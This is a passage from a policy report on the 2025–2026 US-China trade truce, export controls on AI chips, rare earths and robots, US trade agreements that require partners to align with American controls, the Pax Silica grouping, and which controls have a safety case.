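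The low share fits the American complaint that China is holding back, but it has other possible causes. American manufacturers have been looking for other suppliers since the shortages of 2025. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors will be barred from using any magnets made in China, and some have presumably begun to switch already. Export totals don't show how much of the shortfall comes from China refusing licences and how much from Americans ordering less.

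### What each side added meanwhile

The truce suspends particular measures but puts no general limit on new ones, and both governments have since adopted more. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers an unacceptable security risk. On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Four days later it protested that the United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and had sanctioned Chinese companies over the alleged theft of trade secrets (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The remote-access rule followed on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

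China has also made it riskier for companies to obey American controls. On 30 November three US government bodies warned that new Chinese regulations could let the authorities seize a company's assets if it complied with American sanctions or export controls. They said companies could get into trouble for finding suppliers outside China or investigating their supply chains, and that China might stop some managers from leaving the country. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard and said the regulations did not target any particular country, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). A multinational could therefore be penalized in one country for obeying the other's law, even if both governments keep every suspension they promised.

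The same day, China announced that exports of certain legged robots, their joints and related software would require a licence from 29 December. The controls apply to robots that meet thresholds such as moving at 20 kilometres an hour and working reliably above 55°C or below −30°C (The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026)). The ministry justified the controls by saying that such robots can do reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and the thresholds do suit outdoor military work better than factory work. It also said that, before the announcement, it had notified governments with which it holds export control talks (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)).

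Bloomberg nevertheless called the controls a tit-for-tat response to the American restrictions of July (*China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). China has the market power to make the controls hurt, since its companies shipped 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026. The announcement came two weeks before another meeting between Trump and Xi, so China may have wanted something new to bargain with. But it also cut the share price of Unitree, a leading Chinese robot maker, by 8 percent in a day, which is a real loss to accept for a bargaining chip.

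The truce had more influence on the American tariff plan of 25 November. The plan would restore the old 20 percent rate on most Chinese goods, or impose up to 40 percent if talks with China fail. The higher rate would restore most of the earlier threat of 44 percent, which combined the 20 percent rate with another 24 points that the United States had been holding back. Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) explains that the plan takes China's commitments of October 2025 into account. Some products would face an additional tariff of only 10 percent, and others none. *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), from the law firm Kelley Drye, links the full exemptions to American promises under the Board of Trade.

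US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that total rates would stay within the earlier deals and that the plan would "top up a few percentage points", according to Inquisitr's *Trump administration proposes 20% duty on most Chinese imports* (2026). Most Chinese goods already carry a forced-labour duty of 12.5 percent, so the increase would be 7.5 points. The truce may also have affected the timing. Ruberry (2026), in *US tariffs target Chinese 'overcapacity'*, relayed a Bloomberg report in August that Washington meant to impose a tariff of exactly this size before the September summit. Washington did not propose one until two months after the summit. It may have waited because it wanted a good meeting, though the legal work could have taken that long anyway.

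### China's charge that the chip rule broke the understanding

The day after the United States issued the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion.

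The Busan terms, as published by either government, do not forbid the remote-access rule. The United States promised to suspend one export rule, the affiliates rule, but did not promise to leave its chip controls unchanged. The Commerce Department also describes the remote-access rule as a way to stop people from evading existing restrictions, which would make it enforcement of an old measure. China's best reply is that a truce is pointless if each side may replace a suspended restriction with a different one. Renting chips in Malaysia had been an important way for Chinese developers to get computing power, and the new rule may hurt them more than the affiliates rule would have. This is a reasonable complaint about the spirit of the bargain, but to show a breach China would need some further promise, perhaps one the leaders made in private.

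The United States negotiated over a security control when it agreed to suspend the affiliates rule, although its position is that such controls are not negotiable. Trump said after Busan that the United States would not let anyone else have the most advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that many people saw the suspension as a break with past practice, because the United States had changed the timetable of a published export rule, one not even specific to China, as part of a trade deal. This precedent will make it harder for the United States to convince China that other controls are not negotiable.

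China's response to the rule was restrained, at least at first. Trump and Xi met on 19 November as planned, and both spoke warmly of relations between their countries (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Five days later China extended the minerals pause, although letting it lapse would have been an easy way to punish the United States.

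### Why the suspensions have held

Speed explains a good deal. Neither government repealed what it suspended, so either could bring a measure back with a short notice. The earlier formula gives an idea of how much this matters. With the larger temptation, T = 9, a government had to give next year a weight of at least 0.75 if the other side took a year to respond. If the response takes only a month, the same condition applies to months instead of years, and the yearly weight need only be 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03. Even a government that cared almost nothing about next year would keep its promise. (The calculation assumes that the payoffs build up evenly over time. A government that could win something permanent within the month would not be deterred.)

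Short terms also limit what a government risks by trusting the other. If China stopped delivering rare earths in October, the United States would be free of its own promises by January without having to withdraw from a treaty. In theory, a government that knows when a bargain will end has nothing to lose by cheating just before then. The truce has mostly avoided this problem because neither side treats the expiry date as the end of the relationship. In September, almost seven weeks before the truce was due to expire, they agreed to extend it, and at that month's summit they arranged for the leaders to meet again in November and December.

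The suspended measures would also have hurt the countries imposing them. China's October regime would have required foreign companies across several industries to trace tiny amounts of rare earths, giving them another reason to leave Chinese suppliers. The affiliates rule would have made American exporters investigate who owned their customers. Each government could spare its own companies some trouble by keeping its promise, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from fear of the other side.

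For businesses, however, a two-month promise is of little use. A company deciding whether to build a magnet plant in Texas has to think about the next ten years, and it can't tell from the truce whether Chinese magnets will be available in February. It will probably build the plant if it can afford to. The truce may therefore keep trade flowing while both countries continue to reduce the dependence on each other that makes them keep the truce.

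### Why chip controls stayed outside

The truce has never covered the main American chip controls, which date from 2022. China has also kept its licences for rare earths and other minerals. Each side has kept the restrictions it values most and traded concessions on soybeans, port fees and rules adopted shortly before the talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

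Domestic politics also keep chips out of the bargain. When the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, Congress was already criticising the department for letting too many chips reach China. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of undermining national security by failing to act. A president who traded the controls away would face the same charge. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the newspaper that the rule resulted from political pressure and power struggles between departments. The newspaper is state-owned, but the Treasury's part in writing the rule gives his view some support. If he is right, a bargain between two leaders will not reliably stop measures that start lower down in their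 governments.

There would probably have been no truce in 2025 if it had covered chips, but leaving them out has since become a bigger problem. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, told Ganglani that the dispute has moved from tariffs towards export controls on both sides. The truce is strongest on tariffs, which now matter less than export controls.

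### The cost of having no agreed text

The two governments published separate accounts of the Busan terms, with no joint text, and the accounts differ on points that matter to AI supply chains. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, which would amount to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". In its own account, China did not mention general licences and promised only to suspend the controls of 9 October, which left the status of its April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths in doubt.

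The two governments' accounts of the tariff terms also differed. The White House said China would suspend all the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 2025. China's official notices ended the extra duties on a list of farm products but kept a 10 percent duty on all American goods.

When the United States complains that China has not delivered on rare earths, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether China broke a promise or never made one. China's complaint about the remote-access rule has the same weakness, because "consensus" could mean anything the leaders discussed. This ambiguity makes each side more likely to retaliate over something the other never promised.

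Vagueness has advantages for both governments. Trump could announce that he had eliminated China's mineral controls while Xi kept most of them, and probably neither would have signed the other's version. Publishing a text does not prevent disputes by itself. After the Geneva statement, the two sides quarrelled over chips and licences that it did not name. To prevent such disputes, a text would have to list the measures it covers and specify whether either side may replace them with new ones.

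Companies outside the US and China have the least protection. A European magnet buyer benefits from the suspension of the October regime, because China suspended it worldwide. But the general licences the White House described would help only American users and their suppliers, and Europeans have no seat on the Board of Trade. If the truce ends, they could lose access to materials because of the two countries' dispute.

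### The deadlines ahead

As of 5 December 2026, neither government has announced a further extension. Trump and Xi are to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. Before Shenzhen, Kennedy expected that the two sides might negotiate up to the January deadline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot controls take effect |
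| 5 January 2027 | Public comments close on the US tariff plan |
| 10 January 2027 | The truce expires, including the pause on China's October 2025 regime |
| 25 January 2027 | US hearings on the tariff plan begin |
| 27 January 2027 | China's pause on its minerals ban ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Grace period ends for data centres that already serve Chinese companies |

China's pause of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony lasts 17 days longer than the rest of the truce. If the talks fail in early January, China can wait for the American tariff hearings to begin before deciding whether to reinstate the ban.

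## Trade agreements that require controls

Governments also make agreements that commit them to restrict trade, usually with a country outside the agreement. They do this because a control achieves little if the customer can buy the same thing from someone else. For example, when the United States stopped its own companies from selling advanced tools to Chinese chip factories in 2022, it created an opening for Japan's Tokyo Electron to make those sales instead. This is called "backfilling", and the United States has tried to prevent it through groups of exporting countries, pressure on individual allies and, since 2025, trade agreements.

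### Export-control clubs

COCOM was the main export control group of the Cold War. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, eventually had 17 members and had no founding treaty. The members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, and each member enforced them under its own law.

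COCOM decided by unanimity, so any member could keep an item off the lists. But once an item was listed, a government that wanted to let a company sell it to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any member could refuse. The veto over exceptions favoured the member that wanted the strictest controls, usually the United States.

The United States also used aid and trade to enforce the rules. Under a 1951 law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. In response, Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

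COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on the control lists by consensus, so any member can veto what goes on them, which favours those that want fewer controls. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, so members can no longer veto one another's exports.

Consensus also becomes harder as a club grows. If each member independently had a 97 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 60 percent with 17 members and about 28 percent with 42. In practice, one determined opponent matters more than the size of the club. Russia has blocked most new items since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it has little reason to help write lists that other members use against it.

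In 2024 Britain, France, Japan and several other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and other new technologies without waiting for Russia to agree. The United States followed that September and waived most of its licence requirements on these items for countries with equivalent controls. Countries that adopted the controls could therefore trade these items more freely with the United States.

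### Matching controls on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan faced more direct pressure because they make equipment that Chinese chip factories need. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments on wider controls, but the three never published it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced machines in ASML's previous generation. Neither country's rules named China.

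The United States could also control some of this equipment itself. In October 2023 it claimed authority over certain older ASML machines if they contained any American parts, even though ASML assembles them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government could hardly keep ASML's sales free of controls, but it could apply the controls itself. A year later it brought those machines under its own licensing, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, among others.

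Allies that matched American controls risked retaliation from China. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule on chipmaking equipment, China announced that it would require licenses for gallium and germanium exports. The timing suggests a warning to American allies, though the United States was probably a target too. The allied controls also left gaps. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) still urged Washington to rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

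### The economic security clauses

The United States had no treaty that obliged the Dutch or the Japanese to match its controls. Since October 2025, it has tried to create such obligations through economic security clauses, which commit a trading partner to match or support US controls on other countries.

The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States on 26 October 2025 has one of the strictest export control requirements. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and make sure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. Article 5.1 covers imports. If the United States restricts a third country's goods or services for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt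 a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one.

If the United States put a 50 percent tariff on Chinese servers and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to restrict Chinese servers to a similar degree, even if it had no dispute with China and its own data centre operators wanted to buy them. Malaysia could object that the clause applies only to a "shared" concern, but the agreement provides no neutral judge to decide whether the concern is shared.

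The phrase "in force" is also unclear, since it could mean the controls in force when Malaysia signed or those in force at any later time. On the second reading, Malaysia agreed to support rules that the United States had not yet written, including the remote-access rule of November 2026, which treats Malaysia as a likely smuggling route.

The United States promised much less on controls than Malaysia did. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls, but it did not promise to license any chips.

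Such a clause can also put the partner in breach of its other treaties. If Malaysia banned exports of certain chips to China or raised a tariff above its bound rate, China could complain to the WTO. Malaysia's agreement with the United States would be no defence, because China never signed it. Malaysia would have to invoke the security exception on its own behalf and would struggle to show an emergency in its relations with China.

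### Strict terms and weak institutions

Garcia-Santaolalla (2026), in *Trade Law and Economic Security*, compared the Malaysian agreement with four others. The table gives her findings and adds Indonesia's terms from the text in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026). The tariffs were charged on top of ordinary American duties, and each agreement exempted some goods.

| Partner | Promise on American export controls | Additional US tariff agreed | Notice needed to leave |
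|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | "align with all unilateral export controls" | up to 19% | 180 days |
| Guatemala | the same | up to 10% | 90 days |
| Indonesia | "align with U.S. export controls" | 19% | 30 days |
| El Salvador | cooperation and "best efforts" | up to 10% | 90 days |
| Argentina | "best efforts", within its own law | up to 10% | 6 months |
| Cambodia | "case-by-case", when the US asks | up to 19% | 6 months |

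Garcia-Santaolalla calls the five agreements she studied "institutionally thin but substantively intrusive". They impose terms on the partner's tariffs, subsidies, labour law and digital rules, but none relies on a neutral tribunal. If either side thinks the other has broken the Malaysian agreement, it may act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. This favours the United States because it has the larger market to close.

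She argues that the short notice periods and lopsided duties are deliberate. In her view, the United States still uses trade law, but now to keep its leverage and align partners with its policies. Older agreements aimed at lasting mutual limits. She also sees the differences in wording as evidence that partners can bargain. Cambodia, for instance, secured repeated references to its "sovereign interests".

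It is harder to explain why some partners got softer terms than others. Malaysia's strict terms make sense because it has many data centres and a large chip-packaging industry, but Guatemala's terms are just as strict and it has neither on a comparable scale. Bargaining power alone does not explain the pattern either, since Cambodia got softer wording than Argentina despite being hardly stronger.

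Indonesia also negotiated some terms out of its agreement. Its government said the United States had dropped articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea and border defence, leaving an agreement "purely related to trade", according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The Indonesian text does lack the limits on buying nuclear reactors that Malaysia accepted, but it still requires Indonesia to align with American export controls, a duty that concerns security as well as trade.

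In the same agreement, Indonesia promised to lift restrictions on its own exports to the United States, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) notes. The agreement would therefore loosen Indonesia's controls on exports to the United States while tightening them for buyers on an American blacklist.

### What the partners received

In return for their promises, the partners mainly received lower American tariffs. That benefit ended in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the underlying tariffs because the president had no power to impose them. Malaysia has still not ratified its agreement, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. Indonesia's agreement has also stalled, as The Straits Times' *Indonesia sees silver lining in new US tariffs despite global backlash* reported in November.

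The tariffs the United States proposed that month gave partners a new reason to cooperate. The US Trade Representative intends to cap rates at the levels in its trade deals, whether finished or still under negotiation. Vietnam would face a tariff of 20 percent if it reaches an agreement and 35 percent if talks fail, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump unveils new tariffs over excess industrial capacity* (2026).

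Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, objected that his country was already paying a 10 percent forced-labour duty and that total duties must not exceed 19 percent. "We were the first to sign", he said, and "you promised us a 19% tariff rate" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*). The complaint is politically fair but legally weak, because even if the agreement were in force, Article 7.4 would let either side impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices or for its economic security.

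Alongside its trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia planned to buy semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment worth an estimated $150 billion, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). A year later the United States began requiring a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, so it could block some of the purchases Malaysia had planned.

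Governments still want these agreements because most of their trade with the United States does not involve AI. Thailand agreed on the key terms of its deal on 17 November 2026, the day after the remote-access rule put it in the same position as Malaysia. Its commerce minister said the chip restrictions affected about 0.7 percent of Thailand's chip imports, whereas its exports to the United States were worth $70 billion in 2025 (CNA's *Thailand to seek US tariff cut after reaching key terms*).

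### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a wider grouping, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain and reduce its members' dependence on China. Eight countries joined the United States at its first summit in Washington in December 2025. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration there, but the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates did not, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. (The broadcaster's count of eight includes those two.)

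The UAE, Qatar and Greece had signed the Pax Silica declaration by the time India joined in February 2026 (Sengupta, *'Historic milestone': India-US sign declaration on key AI initiative 'Pax Silica'*, 2026). By June, the members included Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He defends the grouping but acknowledges the criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

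On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, did not sign. This may be more because they were not invited than because they refused, since the signing took place at a retreat for the group's founders.

The ten declared that protecting sensitive AI technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". (The declaration refers to AI as "super intelligence", the US government's new name for it.) They planned working groups and proposed five topics, including supply chain cooperation and security. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they accepted no specific duties, and the declaration has no enforcement procedure or exit clause. Business Today overstated the declaration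 when it reported that the signatories had committed to strengthening safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of AI technology.

The declaration may still influence how governments use the security exception. Its definition of sensitive technologies covers anything in the AI supply chain that would give a hostile actor a military advantage or "undue economic leverage" over the members. The GATT's exception does not mention economic leverage. A member could cite the declaration to show a panel that its stated security interest was genuine, although the panel would not treat the declaration as an amendment to the GATT.

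Pax Silica has not yet protected its members from one another's controls. The signatories recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but did not promise it. The next day the United States issued the remote-access rule, which subjected Singapore, one of the ten signatories, to the same special licensing as Malaysia and Thailand.

### The allies' reaction to losing Mythos and Fable

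Partners that accept American controls mostly want reliable access to American technology in return. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how little they could count on it. It made no exception for Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, although all share intelligence with Washington (The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026)). The Netherlands and Japan lost access even though they had matched American equipment controls.

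French politicians from different parties drew much the same conclusion, according to LeMagIT's *Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). Philippe Latombe, a centrist member of parliament, said nobody could still deny that there was a "kill switch" for technology that Europeans use. Jordan Bardella, leader of the far-right National Rally, called AI a major question of national sovereignty, and the former prime minister Gabriel Attal wrote that the AI war had begun. The News International reported that the French and German intelligence services were turning to European suppliers.

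The immediate harm was probably modest. Anthropic had launched the two models only three days before the order, its older models kept working, and the government lifted the controls after eighteen days. The allies were alarmed that the government could impose controls again, perhaps after a hospital or a power company had come to depend on such a model.

The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A legal rule to this effect would not have helped the allies much, because the order treated every foreign country alike and the allies wanted better treatment than other foreigners got.

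European researchers disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop its own models, and Gitta Kutyniok of the University of Munich called for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats of trade measures.

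### Guaranteed access

A promise of continued access to a model has to come from the government that can order the developer to cut off that access. A contract with the developer alone would not be enough. A German bank could have had a perfect contract with Anthropic in June and still lost access to the model, because Anthropic had to obey the American government.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose such promises under the name "negotiated access guarantees". They do not expect a guarantee to be enough on its own, so they also want countries to run models on their own hardware, keep downloadable models in reserve, pool computing power with their neighbours, train specialists and fix basic security weaknesses. These measures would limit the damage if a supplier broke its promise.

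Downloadable models are a less secure reserve than they seem. They become outdated, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their models.

A guarantee of access would help the United States win customers. But a government that discovers a dangerous capability in a model may want to stop access within hours, before it knows which customers are a risk, so it will insist on an exception for such cases. An exception as broad as "essential security" would leave customers with almost no guarantee, but no president is likely to sign an agreement with a very narrow one.

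A partner that keeps chips and models from reaching China removes much of the reason for restricting sales to that partner, so it can reasonably ask for secure supply in return. The Malaysian agreement commits Malaysia to such controls but lets the United States choose whether to provide secure supply.

### Safer trade or rival blocs

Supporters argue that these agreements make trade among members safer. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, says rivals use dependency "as a leash" (Hudson Institute). On this view, a government can open its market to partners only if it trusts them not to pass sensitive goods on or use their own chokepoints against it. Some evidence supports this. The United States waived licences in 2024 for countries that had adopted equivalent controls, and exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from the foreign direct product rule. Pax Silica also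 plans a faster customs route through Panama for members' AI goods, with advance approval and cargo checks.

Critics see the same agreements as a way to divide the world into blocs and make small countries join one. Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) responded to this worry in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), where the first question is whether Article 5.1 forces Malaysia to follow American sanctions and undermines its neutrality. Under Article 5.3, the United States may end the agreement and restore the old tariff if Malaysia signs a trade deal that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" and consultations fail. Pressure could also come from China, which now claims the power to punish companies that comply with American controls.

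The two views are compatible, since a bloc can be safer for its members and more coercive towards everyone else. Which view fits a particular agreement better depends largely on whether the supplier has promised anything it could not withdraw without harming itself. The licence waivers of 2024 come closer to such a promise than the recent trade agreements do, because they gave partners a definite benefit for adopting controls, though Washington can still revoke them. Under the Malaysian agreement, even full compliance would earn only a chance of better treatment.

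It is also too early to say that the trade agreements have caused any division. The Malaysian and Indonesian agreements are not in force, and Malaysia, at least, shows no sign of choosing a side. At an event for a car plant that the Chinese company BYD had built in Malaysia, Johari demanded the 19 percent rate that he said Washington had promised.

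## Deciding which controls a treaty should leave in place

An adviser who wants a treaty to forbid export controls has to say which ones it should still allow. A treaty that guaranteed Malaysia its AI chips could also guarantee them to a government that wanted them for weapons. Trade law treats an export restriction mainly as a harm that one country does to another, but many AI risk researchers see chip controls as one of the few available ways to slow dangerous uses of AI. However, any far-reaching agreement on AI safety would need China's participation, and controls aimed at China may destroy the trust it requires.

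The United States and China agree on many of the risks of AI, including attacks on infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and AI agents that act outside their users' control, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They disagree about whether restricting trade reduces these risks.

### What chip controls can do for safety

The simplest argument for the controls is that they slow military use, although Chinese military bodies have still obtained Nvidia chips. An army can probably get a few hundred chips on the black market, enough to run an existing model, but a developer would have much more trouble getting the hundred thousand it needs to train a new one. The controls therefore probably do more to delay new models than to keep armies from using existing ones. The delay is hard to measure because armies do not disclose what they cannot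 do.

Chip controls may also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals and small states. A criminal gang is unlikely to train its own model when it can download one, and the best downloadable models are Chinese, so slower training in China would delay a gang's access to a given capability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But attackers were using these models four years after the controls began, so the controls can at most have postponed the problem.

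How much time could they buy? Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a developer with 1/r of the leader's computing power will be able to train an equally large model after a delay of

6 × log₂ r months,

where log₂ r is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to r. A developer with half the leader's computing power is six months behind, and one with an eighth is 18 months behind. A smuggling route that doubled its supply would give back six of those months. So would a more efficient way of training that halved the computing power it needed, and export controls on chips can do little about that.

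The time that an export control provides is useful only if somebody uses it, for example to repair software that a new model could attack. The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the US government eighteen days, in which it obtained security commitments from Anthropic. The order was clumsy, but a treaty that banned all such orders would prevent a government from stopping foreign access to a model after discovering that the model was dangerous.

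The last argument for the controls is that they give the United States leverage. They may also make it more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI risks. But a control gives a government leverage only if the government might lift it in return for something. In September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the United States had taken all export controls "that are national security issues" off the table, according to The Korea Times. In November, Trump suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), but he did not ask for any safety commitment in return.

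Export controls also provide a less obvious kind of leverage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that they concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to accept inspections for an agreement to work. The paper also notes that a long American lead might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while, because Washington could regulate the leading developers by itself. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether the United States preferred an agreement or a lead long enough to do without one.

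### What the controls cost

*Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), written before the controls on AI were introduced, argued that export controls work best on tangible goods with few suppliers, whereas much of AI consists of software and skills. It made an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make chips, where the United States later concentrated its controls. The paper's evidence of commercial harm is weaker. It partly attributed a fall in the American share of the satellite components market, from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999, to a 1999 law, but most of that fall must have come before the law could have had much effect.

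The most familiar objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Trump accepted it on 20 November 2026, saying that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). The usual reply is that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway. Bessent's statement the same week that China was ordering few H200s, although it could buy them with a licence, supports this reply, but Beijing's own curbs also hold orders down. It may be too late to test the objection, because a country that has been cut off once has good reason to build its own industry even after the seller relents. A treaty that lifted the controls now would therefore not restore the old dependence.

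Controls also give companies an incentive to evade them. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the US government left its 2025 diffusion rule unenforced, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. This is stronger evidence that enforcement was weak than that the controls can't be enforced. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expects the remote-access rule to affect China much more than blacklisting a single company would. But closing each route around the controls extends them to more countries, as happened with Malaysia and Thailand.

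Evasion also harms safety, because a government cannot inspect chips that it cannot find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, of which Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest belong to smaller companies that have nothing to hide, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner, and nobody knows how many of those were smuggled. Export controls can help inspectors by keeping legal chips in fewer countries, but they can also make inspectors' work harder by giving other buyers a reason to hide their chips.

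A third drawback is retaliation. The analyst Paul Triolo said in September that Chinese officials regarded any new American control as a violation of the Busan truce. Yet China extended its pause on the minerals ban eight days after the United States issued the remote-access rule. It may still retaliate against the next measure. The US Senate has added the Match Act to its annual defence bill. The act would require the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to align more closely with American restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

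The hardest harm to reduce is the signal that controls send about American intentions. George Chen of The Asia Group said before the Shenzhen summit that Beijing was watching for a shift from "strategic stability to strategic containment". American officials have done little to dispel that fear. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump promised cooperation on AI safeguards but also said that whoever wins in AI "wins". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, concluded that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

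These two aims are compatible as long as the cooperation is modest. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 while competing in almost everything else. The two aims conflict once an agreement limits how powerful anyone's models may become. If such a limit took effect while the United States was ahead and still withholding chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind.

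### Which controls have a safety case

The case for leaving a control in place is strongest when the control limits a danger both sides recognise and exempts buyers who accept checks. The table applies these two criteria to measures the two governments have adopted.

| Control | Danger it could limit | Safety case for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for large orders of leading AI chips | Training models for weapons or cyberattacks | Strong for large orders, weaker if civilian buyers have no way to qualify |
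| US remote-access rule | The same training in rented data centres | Fairly strong, but not for treating Malaysian operators worse than American ones |
| US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Cyberattacks by foreign users | Strong for a short emergency, weak for a ban on every foreigner |
| US fee of 25 percent on H200 sales | None, since a chip is as dangerous after payment | None |
| China's licences for certain legged robots | Military reconnaissance | Moderate, since the thresholds suit military work |
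| China's suspended ban on gallium and other minerals for the US | Radars and other weapons | Weak, since ordinary licences can already exclude military buyers |
| China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres | Dependence on a rival, which is a different danger | Very weak |

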